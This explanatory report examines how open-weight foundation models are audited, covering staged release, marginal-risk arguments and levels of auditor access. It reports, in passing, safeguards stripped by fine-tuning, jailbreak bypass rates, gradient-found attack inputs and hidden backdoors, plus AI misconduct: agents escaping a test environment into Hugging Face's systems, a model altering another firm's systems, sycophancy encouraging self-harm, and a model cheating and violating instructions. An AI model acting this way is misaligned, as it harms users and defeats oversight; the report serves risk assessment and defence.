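# Auditing Open Foundation Models and the Role of Public Feedback

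## Open models, audits and public feedback explained

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many uses. Familiar examples include the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. An audit is a structured examination of a model or its developer against stated criteria, and it ends in a finding that someone can act on. Public feedback is what people other than the developer and appointed experts contribute to an audit, from comments on its scope to reports of failures.

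Open weights make auditing harder because a developer who publishes them can no longer restrict access, monitor use or withdraw the release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reviewed the protocols of an earlier framework for advanced AI and found that many of them assume the developer can do all three.

### Weights and the scale of release

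A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, the developer runs the model on enormous amounts of text or images and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the outputs fit the data. The weights then contain whatever the model has learned. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Someone who has that file and the code for the network's structure can run the model without contacting Meta. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own data.

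*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradient from fully closed to fully open systems, along which developers decide separately about the weights, training data, code and documentation. DeepMind's Chinchilla is at the closed end because the company kept it entirely private. GPT-4 is more open, since OpenAI kept the weights but let customers send requests through an API, an interface between their software and the company's servers. Open-weight models are further along the gradient, and the research group Epoch AI sorts them by license. It lists Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as restricted in use and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a release near that end, a national model that a Swiss public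 consortium trained on public supercomputers and published with its data and training code.

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", but few models meet the standard definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. That definition asks for the data recipe, and when Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, none included it. An auditor with only the weights can test what a model does but has no record of what went into it.

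People who can download a model may not be able to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B locally takes between eight and twelve Nvidia H100 chips, depending on numerical precision and input length, and that each chip costs about $25,000. Renting machines lowers that barrier, and some small models run on a personal computer. The expense limits who can check a model as well as who can misuse it. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

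### Why open weights are a special case for auditors

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the risks of open-weight models are hard to manage because people can modify the models however they like, use them without oversight, and spread them irreversibly.

Modification matters because it can remove many of a chatbot's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are filters that run beside the model, and a person who runs the model at home can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and further training can weaken them. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, and they expect that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. Fine-tuning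 on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safety training unintentionally. An auditor who finds that the published model refuses dangerous requests has therefore learned less about the versions that people will run.

Nobody can monitor every use of an open model. A company that serves a model through its own API can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts, but it can't see how a copy is used on someone else's machine. Firms that host open models or pass requests to them can see some of the traffic. On one such service, OpenRouter, eight of the ten most-used models by volume of text in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla. Those counts leave out private use, which an auditor would most want to examine.

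Casper and colleagues illustrate the third fact, that no one can recall a release, by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) adds that a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and that people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old one.

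Openness also helps auditors in other ways. Researchers can repeat a developer's tests instead of trusting them, and red teams can attack the model with the tools a real attacker would have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that findings about AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the models and the software around them. A finding about one published set of weights avoids this problem because the downloaded file doesn't change, though the finding may not hold for modified copies.

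### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the leading open-weight models lagged on December 3, 2026, by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days before December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. This lag grows every day until the next strong open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

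Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so these figures show little sign of the gap closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open-weight model of October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking skills.

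The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. This is probably because developers of open models train toward the public tests, either deliberately or by failing to filter the questions out of their data. But the figure for private tests may be too high, since testers often ran the open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

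A lag of three months is therefore probably near the low end for late 2026. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. Even by the longest of these estimates, an ability that first appears in a public closed model appears in a downloadable one within a year, which is roughly how long auditors have to prepare for it.

### What counts as an audit

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the digital-rights organization Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) found that writers on AI policy often treat auditing, evaluation, impact assessment and red teaming as interchangeable. This matters because, as Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) point out in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, without a clear understanding of audit practice, outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim that someone has audited its product.

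*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) uses an older definition from software engineering. It cites a standard from the engineering association IEEE, under which an auditor independently checks whether software, and the process behind it, meets the regulations, standards, plans and similar requirements that apply. The auditor therefore needs something to check against. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an external audit must reach an outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that other people can act on it.

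This separates an audit from three activities that auditors often borrow:

- A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, useful for comparing models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 comes from benchmarks, and nobody can tell from that number whether Moonshot was right to publish the weights.
- An **evaluation** is any measurement or assessment of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator may report that a model completes 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks and leave it there. An auditor needs to know what percentage would have been too high, and Bogen recommends settling that before the test.
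- **Red teaming** means attacking a model on purpose to bring out bad behavior. Bogen notes that it serves two different aims. To discover unforeseen harms, an organizer needs a broad range of testers who are free to use the system in realistic ways. To find out whether a particular safeguard holds, specialists with a defined protocol may do better.

An audit can cover the developer as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the leading AI companies to have access to non-public records and to examine information security, internal use of models and how each company makes safety decisions. They argue that a model can do harm even if no customer ever uses it.

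*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the developer. The developer's own staff conduct first-party audits, contractors such as the big accounting and consulting firms conduct second-party audits, and independent organizations with no contract with the developer conduct third-party audits. This relationship matters because auditors' judgment can suffer when the company they are examining has chosen, paid or employed them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes clear precedent for this in other fields.

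In practice, the line between contractor and independent auditor is blurry. An outside group usually needs the developer's permission to see a closed model's internals. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers grant this permission through custom contracts, which leave them substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Under the strict definition, such a group is a second-party auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Open weights remove part of the problem because a university or charity can download the model and test it without permission, though it still has no right to the training data or the developer's internal records.

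### The five stages of an audit and the release decision

Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, set out five stages for a company's own auditors to follow before a product launches. They illustrate the stages with two hypothetical products, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens for child abuse.

**Scoping** sets the audit's purpose. The auditors review what the product is for and the principles it should meet, then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment of who might be harmed and how badly. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. For the photo booth, the worst likely outcome is an excluded or annoyed customer. A mistake by the screening tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger. A foundation model is harder to scope than either because it has no single intended use, so the auditors must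 choose which uses and misuses to examine.

**Mapping** is a review of what already exists and who built it. The auditors list the people involved, interview them, and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail so that the worst get tested first. They use the interviews to find what the engineers' metrics leave out. For example, a team may have decided that missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, without writing down that this was a choice about values.

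**Artifact collection** means gathering the documentation and using a checklist to find what is missing. The most important documents are the model card, which describes a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes how the training data was collected and what it contains. In the photo booth example, the datasheet gives an early warning because almost 78 percent of the faces in the training set belong to people aged 45 or under.

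During **testing**, the auditors feed the system inputs designed to trigger the failures on their list, then rank each risk by combining how likely the failure is with how severe it would be. They find that the smile detector works less well for some underrepresented groups.

In the **reflection** stage, the results are compared with the expectations set during scoping. Auditors and engineers together write a plan for reducing the risks, and the auditors compile a summary report and a file from which others can reconstruct the key decisions. Raji and colleagues leave open how well a system must perform. If a classifier works better for one group than another, for example, someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Raji and colleagues suggest borrowing risk thresholds from safety engineering, where engineers define the level below which they will tolerate a risk.

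The company's leaders then review the plan and decide whether to launch. In the examples, the photo booth goes ahead after the team retrains the model on more varied faces and asks customers to opt in. The screening tool may be stalled or abandoned. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and that the audit can turn into reputation management.

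Deciding which failures to fix before release matters more for an open-weight model. The plan in Raji and colleagues' scheme can leave some failures for a future version, which is reasonable when the company can replace the current one. But once people have downloaded the weights, the flawed version stays in circulation, so the developer has to fix what it can before release. It can also delay releasing the weights, or stage the release by giving access to progressively larger groups and testing at each step.

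### Where the public can enter

The public can first contribute when auditors set the scope of the audit. Raji and colleagues want the ethical review to include independent experts and marginalized groups. They argue that developers build assumptions into a system without noticing, and that people with other experiences often spot them. People who join at this stage can affect which harms the auditors look for.

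Members of the public can also test open-weight models without an invitation from the developer, though they need powerful hardware or a hosting service to run the largest ones. Bogen's point about red teaming applies here, since finding unforeseen harms requires many kinds of people using the model as they would in ordinary life.

After a model is released, people can submit flaw reports, which document a failure of the model and are addressed to someone who can act on it. Software companies have long paid outside hackers to report security holes, and Raji and colleagues see algorithmic auditing as similar in spirit. When the model is closed, a report to the developer may be enough, because the developer can change the model for everyone at once. A report on an open-weight model also has to reach the companies and individuals who built on it, because, as Tse and colleagues note, a correction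 takes effect only where they choose to adopt it.

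## The case for auditing before release, and the objections

A flaw report about a published model may arrive long after the release, when the developer can no longer do much about it. Several researchers and advocacy groups have therefore called for audits before the weights are released. Critics answer that such an audit is pointless because people will strip the safeguards anyway, that it counts risks that already exist, or that small developers can't afford it. Others think publishing the weights brings better scrutiny than a hired auditor could.

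### The calls for audits

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford University report, proposed that outsiders audit a model during a staged release, with a neutral party choosing who gets early access. A developer that picks its own early testers can leave out the ones most likely to find serious problems.

In August 2023, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now Institute and Electronic Privacy Information Center went further in *Zero Trust AI Governance*. They proposed requiring companies to prove at each phase of a system's life that it is not harmful, so a lack of evidence would count against release.

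The following month Seger and colleagues argued that some highly capable models will be too risky to open-source, at least at first, and that any assessment has to cover what others could do by fine-tuning the model. They favored mandatory auditing so that developers could not simply pick friendly auditors, and they wanted governments to enforce safety measures through liability, licenses or fines when the stakes are high enough. They still considered open release valuable in most cases.

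*To open-source or to not open-source*, a reply on the discussion forum LessWrong, endorsed these conclusions and argued that a healthy system of audits could remove a substantial part of the risk. It based this system on the five-stage internal audit that Raji and colleagues designed, which ends in a decision about whether to launch. But the post also questioned how much of the danger comes from openness, because many of the risks that Seger and colleagues list seemed hard to distinguish from the risks of building and deploying capable models at all.

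MacCarthy (2026) starts from this doubt in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The Trump administration had set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models, which apparently left out those with open weights. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a company should have to reduce the foreseeable risks of a model's ordinary use whether or not it publishes the weights. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, had reached an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy saw no sense in exempting that version from the tests its predecessor needed. Seger and colleagues argue that open release needs an audit because it adds risk, but MacCarthy's argument holds even if it adds none.

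### How staged release makes time for an audit

An auditor's finding can change the release decision only if it arrives before the developer releases the weights. Staged release allows time for this. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened at Columbia University, gives the example of third-party auditors and expert red-teamers who get access before the general public. At each stage, experts can examine how people use the model, and the developer can patch it before giving more people access.

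*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes what each kind of access is good for. People who defend computer systems can start by sending requests to the model on the company's servers, to find and patch weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model through a hosted service, where the company keeps the weights and can monitor customers and cut them off. Vetted safety researchers can get white-box access, which lets them inspect and change the model's internals. Finally, the public gets monitored access, so the company can learn what kinds of misuse to expect once it releases the weights.

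An auditor could use the same stages. With request-only access, the auditor can check how the model behaves as the developer runs it. Hosted fine-tuning lets the auditor see some of the behavior that further training would bring out, while the developer can still stop the release.

Thinking Machines says that access should widen only when the evidence supports it, and does not treat publication as the automatic last stage. It has not yet said what evidence would be enough, how to measure whether society's defenses are ready, or what should pause the process. Without those criteria, the developer is free to move to the next stage whatever the testers find. Thinking Machines also wants the stages to move quickly, because models improve so fast that defenders who spend too long testing one may learn lessons that are already out of date.

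### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai tried a version of this with GLM-5.3, announcing the model on August 14, 2026, but holding back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, selected security partners got access in controlled environments. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI safety organization Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that the weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on August 28.

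Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, shows why the company was worried. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that test whether a model can exploit security flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 130 within six hours, compared with 39 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, so the gain came entirely from later training. The card describes the cyber skills as emergent and says they developed faster than Z.ai expected. This is a little hard to reconcile with Axios's report that the company had deliberately let the model practice cyber tasks to get better at finding vulnerabilities.

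The card doesn't give the results of the partners' safety evaluation or specify a level of risk that would have stopped the release. Readers can see how dangerous the model had become, but not whether any finding could have changed the decision to release it. The two weeks allowed time for testing and perhaps for useful repairs, but outsiders would need to know the criteria and the result to call that an audit.

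Outsiders tested the model once anyone could download it. On September 17 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded versions of Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution. Still, bypass rates this high suggest that the hardening during the delay achieved little.

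The harm people feared was not visible by early October. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release. This counts against the more alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence of safety because attackers rarely announce their tools and Z.ai can't see how people use their copies.

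Two weeks was probably also too short for a government assessment. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on July 8. At that pace, assessors who started on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 would still have been working when the weights came out.

### Inkling and its outside testers

Thinking Machines released the full weights of its own model, Inkling, on launch day in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), but held back those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. The company recommends widening access gradually, but it did little of this with Inkling. It tested the model before the launch, and has published more about that testing than Z.ai included in its model card about its own.

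Four outside organizations got early access to the model. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and whether the model could tell it was being watched. The company also ran its own evaluations. To see what the model could do without its safeguards, it fine-tuned variants that complied with harmful requests. Neither the outside testers nor the company found capabilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from open-weight models already available.

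The company chose the testers, decided what they would test and summarized their findings. The Stanford proposal for a neutral party addresses the choice of testers, but readers would also need the testers' own reports to check the summary. Inkling was an easier case than GLM-5.3 because the company did not consider Inkling one of the most capable models. The company expects to need a different approach for stronger models.

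### If people can strip the safeguards

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that fine-tuning easily removes safety measures and adds dangerous behavior, "as long as capability is there". On this view, attackers would run a modified model that the auditor never examined. The commenter thought auditing might work only if the model could run solely inside a protected framework that checked each request, perhaps with encrypted weights. Tse and colleagues mention such encryption as a promising idea that nobody has yet demonstrated on a frontier model.

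MacCarthy addresses the same objection and accepts that removing the controls from an open model can take minutes. He replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs, and nobody concludes that closed models should have no safeguards. This reply is only partly convincing, because a company that hosts a closed model can still close an abuser's account.

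*To open-source or to not open-source* has a better answer in its author's reply to the commenter, which describes an audit as a process for deciding whether to release a model at all. An auditor who assumes that the safeguards will be removed should measure the capability underneath them because, as the commenter's own condition implies, fine-tuning turns a model into a dangerous tool far more easily when the capability is already there. If the auditor deliberately modifies a copy and still finds little dangerous capability, that finding still applies after release, within the limits of what the auditor tried. If the auditor finds a lot, that is a reason to advise against publishing.

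Developers have already made decisions this way. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra testing and fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks before publishing it. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since, but they don't invalidate the test, because OpenAI had tested the model on the assumption that people would make them.

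The decision need not be a plain yes or no. Tse and colleagues propose three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even counting copies that someone has maliciously fine-tuned.
- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for instance by admitting only vetted researchers or by hosting the model while it evaluates whether to publish.
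- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until a new evaluation.

Checking the safeguards is still worthwhile. Many people use a model without modifying it, and even removable filters prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers. That protection shrinks once a skilled team removes the safeguards and uploads the result, because others can then download the modified copy. Tampering evaluations should test how hard the safeguards are to remove and what the model can do without them.

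The objection does succeed against one kind of audit, in which the auditor tests whether the model refuses harmful requests and then certifies it as safe. The reply that an audit can inform the release decision also holds only if someone is prepared to act on a bad result. MacCarthy accepts this condition and wants the law to ban models that fail their audits.

### Whether only the added risk counts

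A different objection concerns what the auditor should measure. If criminals can already get the same help from a search engine or another model, stopping one more release protects nobody. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this thought into a framework for marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. It has six steps:

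1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people can do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses against it.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, by comparing what the open model allows with what the alternatives allow.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

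Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to review earlier studies of misuse and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of harm. In their own worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The framework therefore does not support a general conclusion that open models add little risk. Their judgment about vulnerabilities dates from early 2024, well before an open-weight model could build working attacks by itself.

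The result of the fourth step depends heavily on which models are used for comparison, as GLM-5.3 shows. It succeeded on 130 ExploitGym tasks, while two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 247 and 293. GLM-5.3 therefore added nothing to what closed models could do, but it nearly doubled the score of Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, which had 70. The comparison with Kimi K3 is probably more relevant to a criminal, because closed models come with safeguards and account checks. A figure from Blanco also suggests that GLM-5.3 added to what criminals could do. It built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations because of its capabilities.

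The fifth step supports the opposite conclusion. eWeek reports that Z.ai's public ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects, which the projects' maintainers can now fix. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on American models blocked its requests for help. A full estimate would have to weigh such benefits against the attacks, and nobody has good numbers for both.

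The main reply to the marginal-risk argument is that small increases in risk accumulate. Tse and colleagues warn that risk can grow substantially over successive releases even when each release looks acceptable on its own. If each new model added 5 percent to the risk left by the one before, the risk would almost double after fourteen releases (1.05^14 ≈ 1.98), yet no auditor would have seen an increase of more than 5 percent. Özcan and colleagues make a similar complaint about gpt-oss, whose developer compared it with a "moving target". Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, the next developer could use it as a point of comparison too. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

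The baseline is changing quickly in hacking. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. A developer who wants to know what one release will change is right to compare it with the models already out, since nobody can withdraw those. A government that wants to know how much risk the country now bears, or where to set a threshold, needs to know the total risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has shifted the threshold for release. An auditor could help by comparing each result with both the models available today and those available on a fixed past date.

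### The burden on small developers

Audits cost money and delay launches, which burdens a company with few staff more than it burdens Meta. This concern has political influence. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion of open models from the American review partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. He agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign went too far in winning an exemption. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, argues in an issue brief that policy should support the open-model ecosystem. Requiring a full audit of every small model on Hugging Face would harm that ecosystem.

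The usual reply is to make the audit depend on what the model can do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights, and Özcan and colleagues want stricter conditions for more advanced systems. The most specific scheme comes from Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and at Z.ai itself. They compare each open release with the best closed models:

| Capability of the open-weight release | What Tse and colleagues recommend |
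|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive evaluation before release, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with the closed frontier | Standardized evaluation protocols and shared safety guidance |
| Well below the closed frontier | Simplified evaluation, and self-governance by the community and industry |

Under this scheme most small developers would have little to do, because their models are far from the frontier. A small company that did build an exceptionally capable model would face the full audit, and should, because the harm an attacker could do with the model doesn't depend on the size of the company that built it.

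It is hard to decide where the top tier should begin. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. A model about six months behind would not need a third-party audit under this scheme. Its successor, GLM-5.3, might have reached the top tier on one skill. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 83.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. It was well behind both at exploiting the vulnerabilities it found. Whether the scheme would have required an audit of GLM-5.3 therefore depends on whether auditors measure each dangerous skill separately, and on which test they use.

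The scheme is also hard to reconcile with another part of the same framework. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users or keep safeguards in place. If that is right, an open model slightly behind the frontier may need a more thorough audit than the closed model ahead of it. A fixed threshold for each kind of dangerous capability would avoid this problem and still spare most small developers.

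A developer can also save effort by retesting only what has changed. Tse and colleagues suggest retesting the affected parts after any material change, such as a change to the training data, the tools a model can use or the way the developer releases it. Later training should also prompt new tests. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but an auditor who relied on the GLM-5.2 results for that reason would have missed a threefold rise in successful attacks on ExploitGym.

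### Whether openness brings enough scrutiny by itself

Some supporters of open models argue instead that publishing the weights is the best way to get a model examined. In an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), the investor David Siegel compares people who rely on closed models to people who trust an oracle they may not examine. A closed model can offer reasons for its answers, but Siegel points out that "an explanation is not an audit". With open weights, anyone with the skill can examine the model directly.

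The record of GLM-5.3 supports this up to a point. CAISI and Anthropic both published assessments within five weeks of the release, and the security firm Irregular added another in October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at multistage attacks in Irregular's tests and violated instructions in a separate evaluation. The public learned more about GLM-5.3's weaknesses from these three groups than from the model card Z.ai published with it. Public criticism of this kind is also harder for a developer to suppress than a report it commissioned.

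But such scrutiny depends on people choosing to provide it. GLM-5.3 attracted a government agency, a rival company and a specialist firm because it was the strongest open model at hacking, and a less famous model may attract nobody. Testers also need equipment. Cornelißen says running GLM-5.3 requires at least 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Tse and colleagues count outside scrutiny among the main benefits of open weights, but say the benefit depends on whether the ecosystem has the skills and coordination to act on what people find. Developers can help by publishing detailed documentation and evaluation data with the weights.

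Scrutiny that begins after a model is published also comes too late to affect the decision to publish it. A month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Fasano and colleagues reported that its safeguards were weak. Hugging Face's counter has since shown 410,074 downloads in a single month. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend giving auditors full access before release, in addition to public scrutiny afterwards.

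## What an auditor can measure with the weights in hand

An auditor may see only a model's replies, or may also have access to the probabilities behind them, the calculations inside the model, or the complete file of weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can get all of these. How much this access improves an audit depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

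### The levels of access

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers called activations. The model uses the last activations to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chatbot's user sees only the tokens the software picked.

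*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access to this process into levels and lists the techniques each level allows. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to chosen inputs | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, search for failures by trial and error |
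| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Use the probabilities to guide the search for failures |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any procedure on the model, but not to copy it | Use gradients, study and alter activations, fine-tune the model |
| White-box | The weights themselves | Copy the model |

Output probabilities show how close a model came to giving a different reply. If a model refuses a dangerous request but gives a 30 percent probability to a reply that begins by agreeing, the refusal is fragile, and a single reply would not show this. Activations can reveal information that affects a reply without appearing in it. A gradient measures how a small change to each weight or input number would change the output, so an auditor can use it to guide the search for an input that makes the model fail, rather than guessing at one.

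The two highest levels of access allow almost the same tests. A company could therefore let auditors run nearly all of them without giving them a copy of the model, either through a special interface or on its own premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Companies have sometimes allowed far less. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

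Auditors don't face these restrictions when the weights are open. In their later paper on open-weight risks, Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety research on a near-frontier model. Companies also resist deep access because the weights might leak. That is a weak reason to refuse an auditor shortly before an open release, since the developer plans to publish the same weights, but it matters if the audit might persuade the developer not to release them.

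Casper, Kolt and colleagues add a separate category, outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests, none of which is provided by publishing the weights.

### The case against relying on replies alone

Auditors of closed models have mostly worked from the models' replies. Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. Testers can find failures this way, but no finite number of queries can prove that there are none unless they make further assumptions. For example, even a huge test set will miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, if none of the tests include that trigger.

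An auditor who sees only replies can't tell which part of a system produced them. If a hosted model refuses a request, the refusal may come from the weights or from a separate filter, which people can leave out when they run their own copies.

A model's replies can also mislead an auditor because a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve this, since language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

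Auditors with access to a model's weights can use gradient methods to find inputs that look like nonsense to people but make the model misbehave. A human tester would be unlikely to think of these inputs. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't, so auditors also test modified copies.

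Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, to show why activations are valuable. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers for conservative and liberal users. With replies alone, the auditor can only collect examples and look for pandering. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, and so is unlikely to pander to them. This is stronger evidence than a large set of replies that show no pandering, although a better classifier might have detected a difference.

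Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least black-box access, because a model's replies are concrete evidence of how that system behaves in practice, and the method works whatever the model's internal design. They leave open when an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models work about as well as white-box ones, and that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect. They base their argument on a survey of techniques and do not measure how much each level of access improves an audit.

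### An experiment on access, data and compute

Cen, Goyal and Ho have since measured this for three audit tasks. In each task they knew the right answer, which a real auditor would not. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to estimate the answer from whatever information an auditor would have.

Goyal and colleagues then varied access, data and compute. For access, they started with the model's answer alone, then added its output scores or probabilities, and then its hidden layers one at a time, beginning with the layer nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries or recorded conversations, and compute by the size of the probe. They trained the probe 64 times for each combination, varying the random choices, and tested it on cases left out of training.

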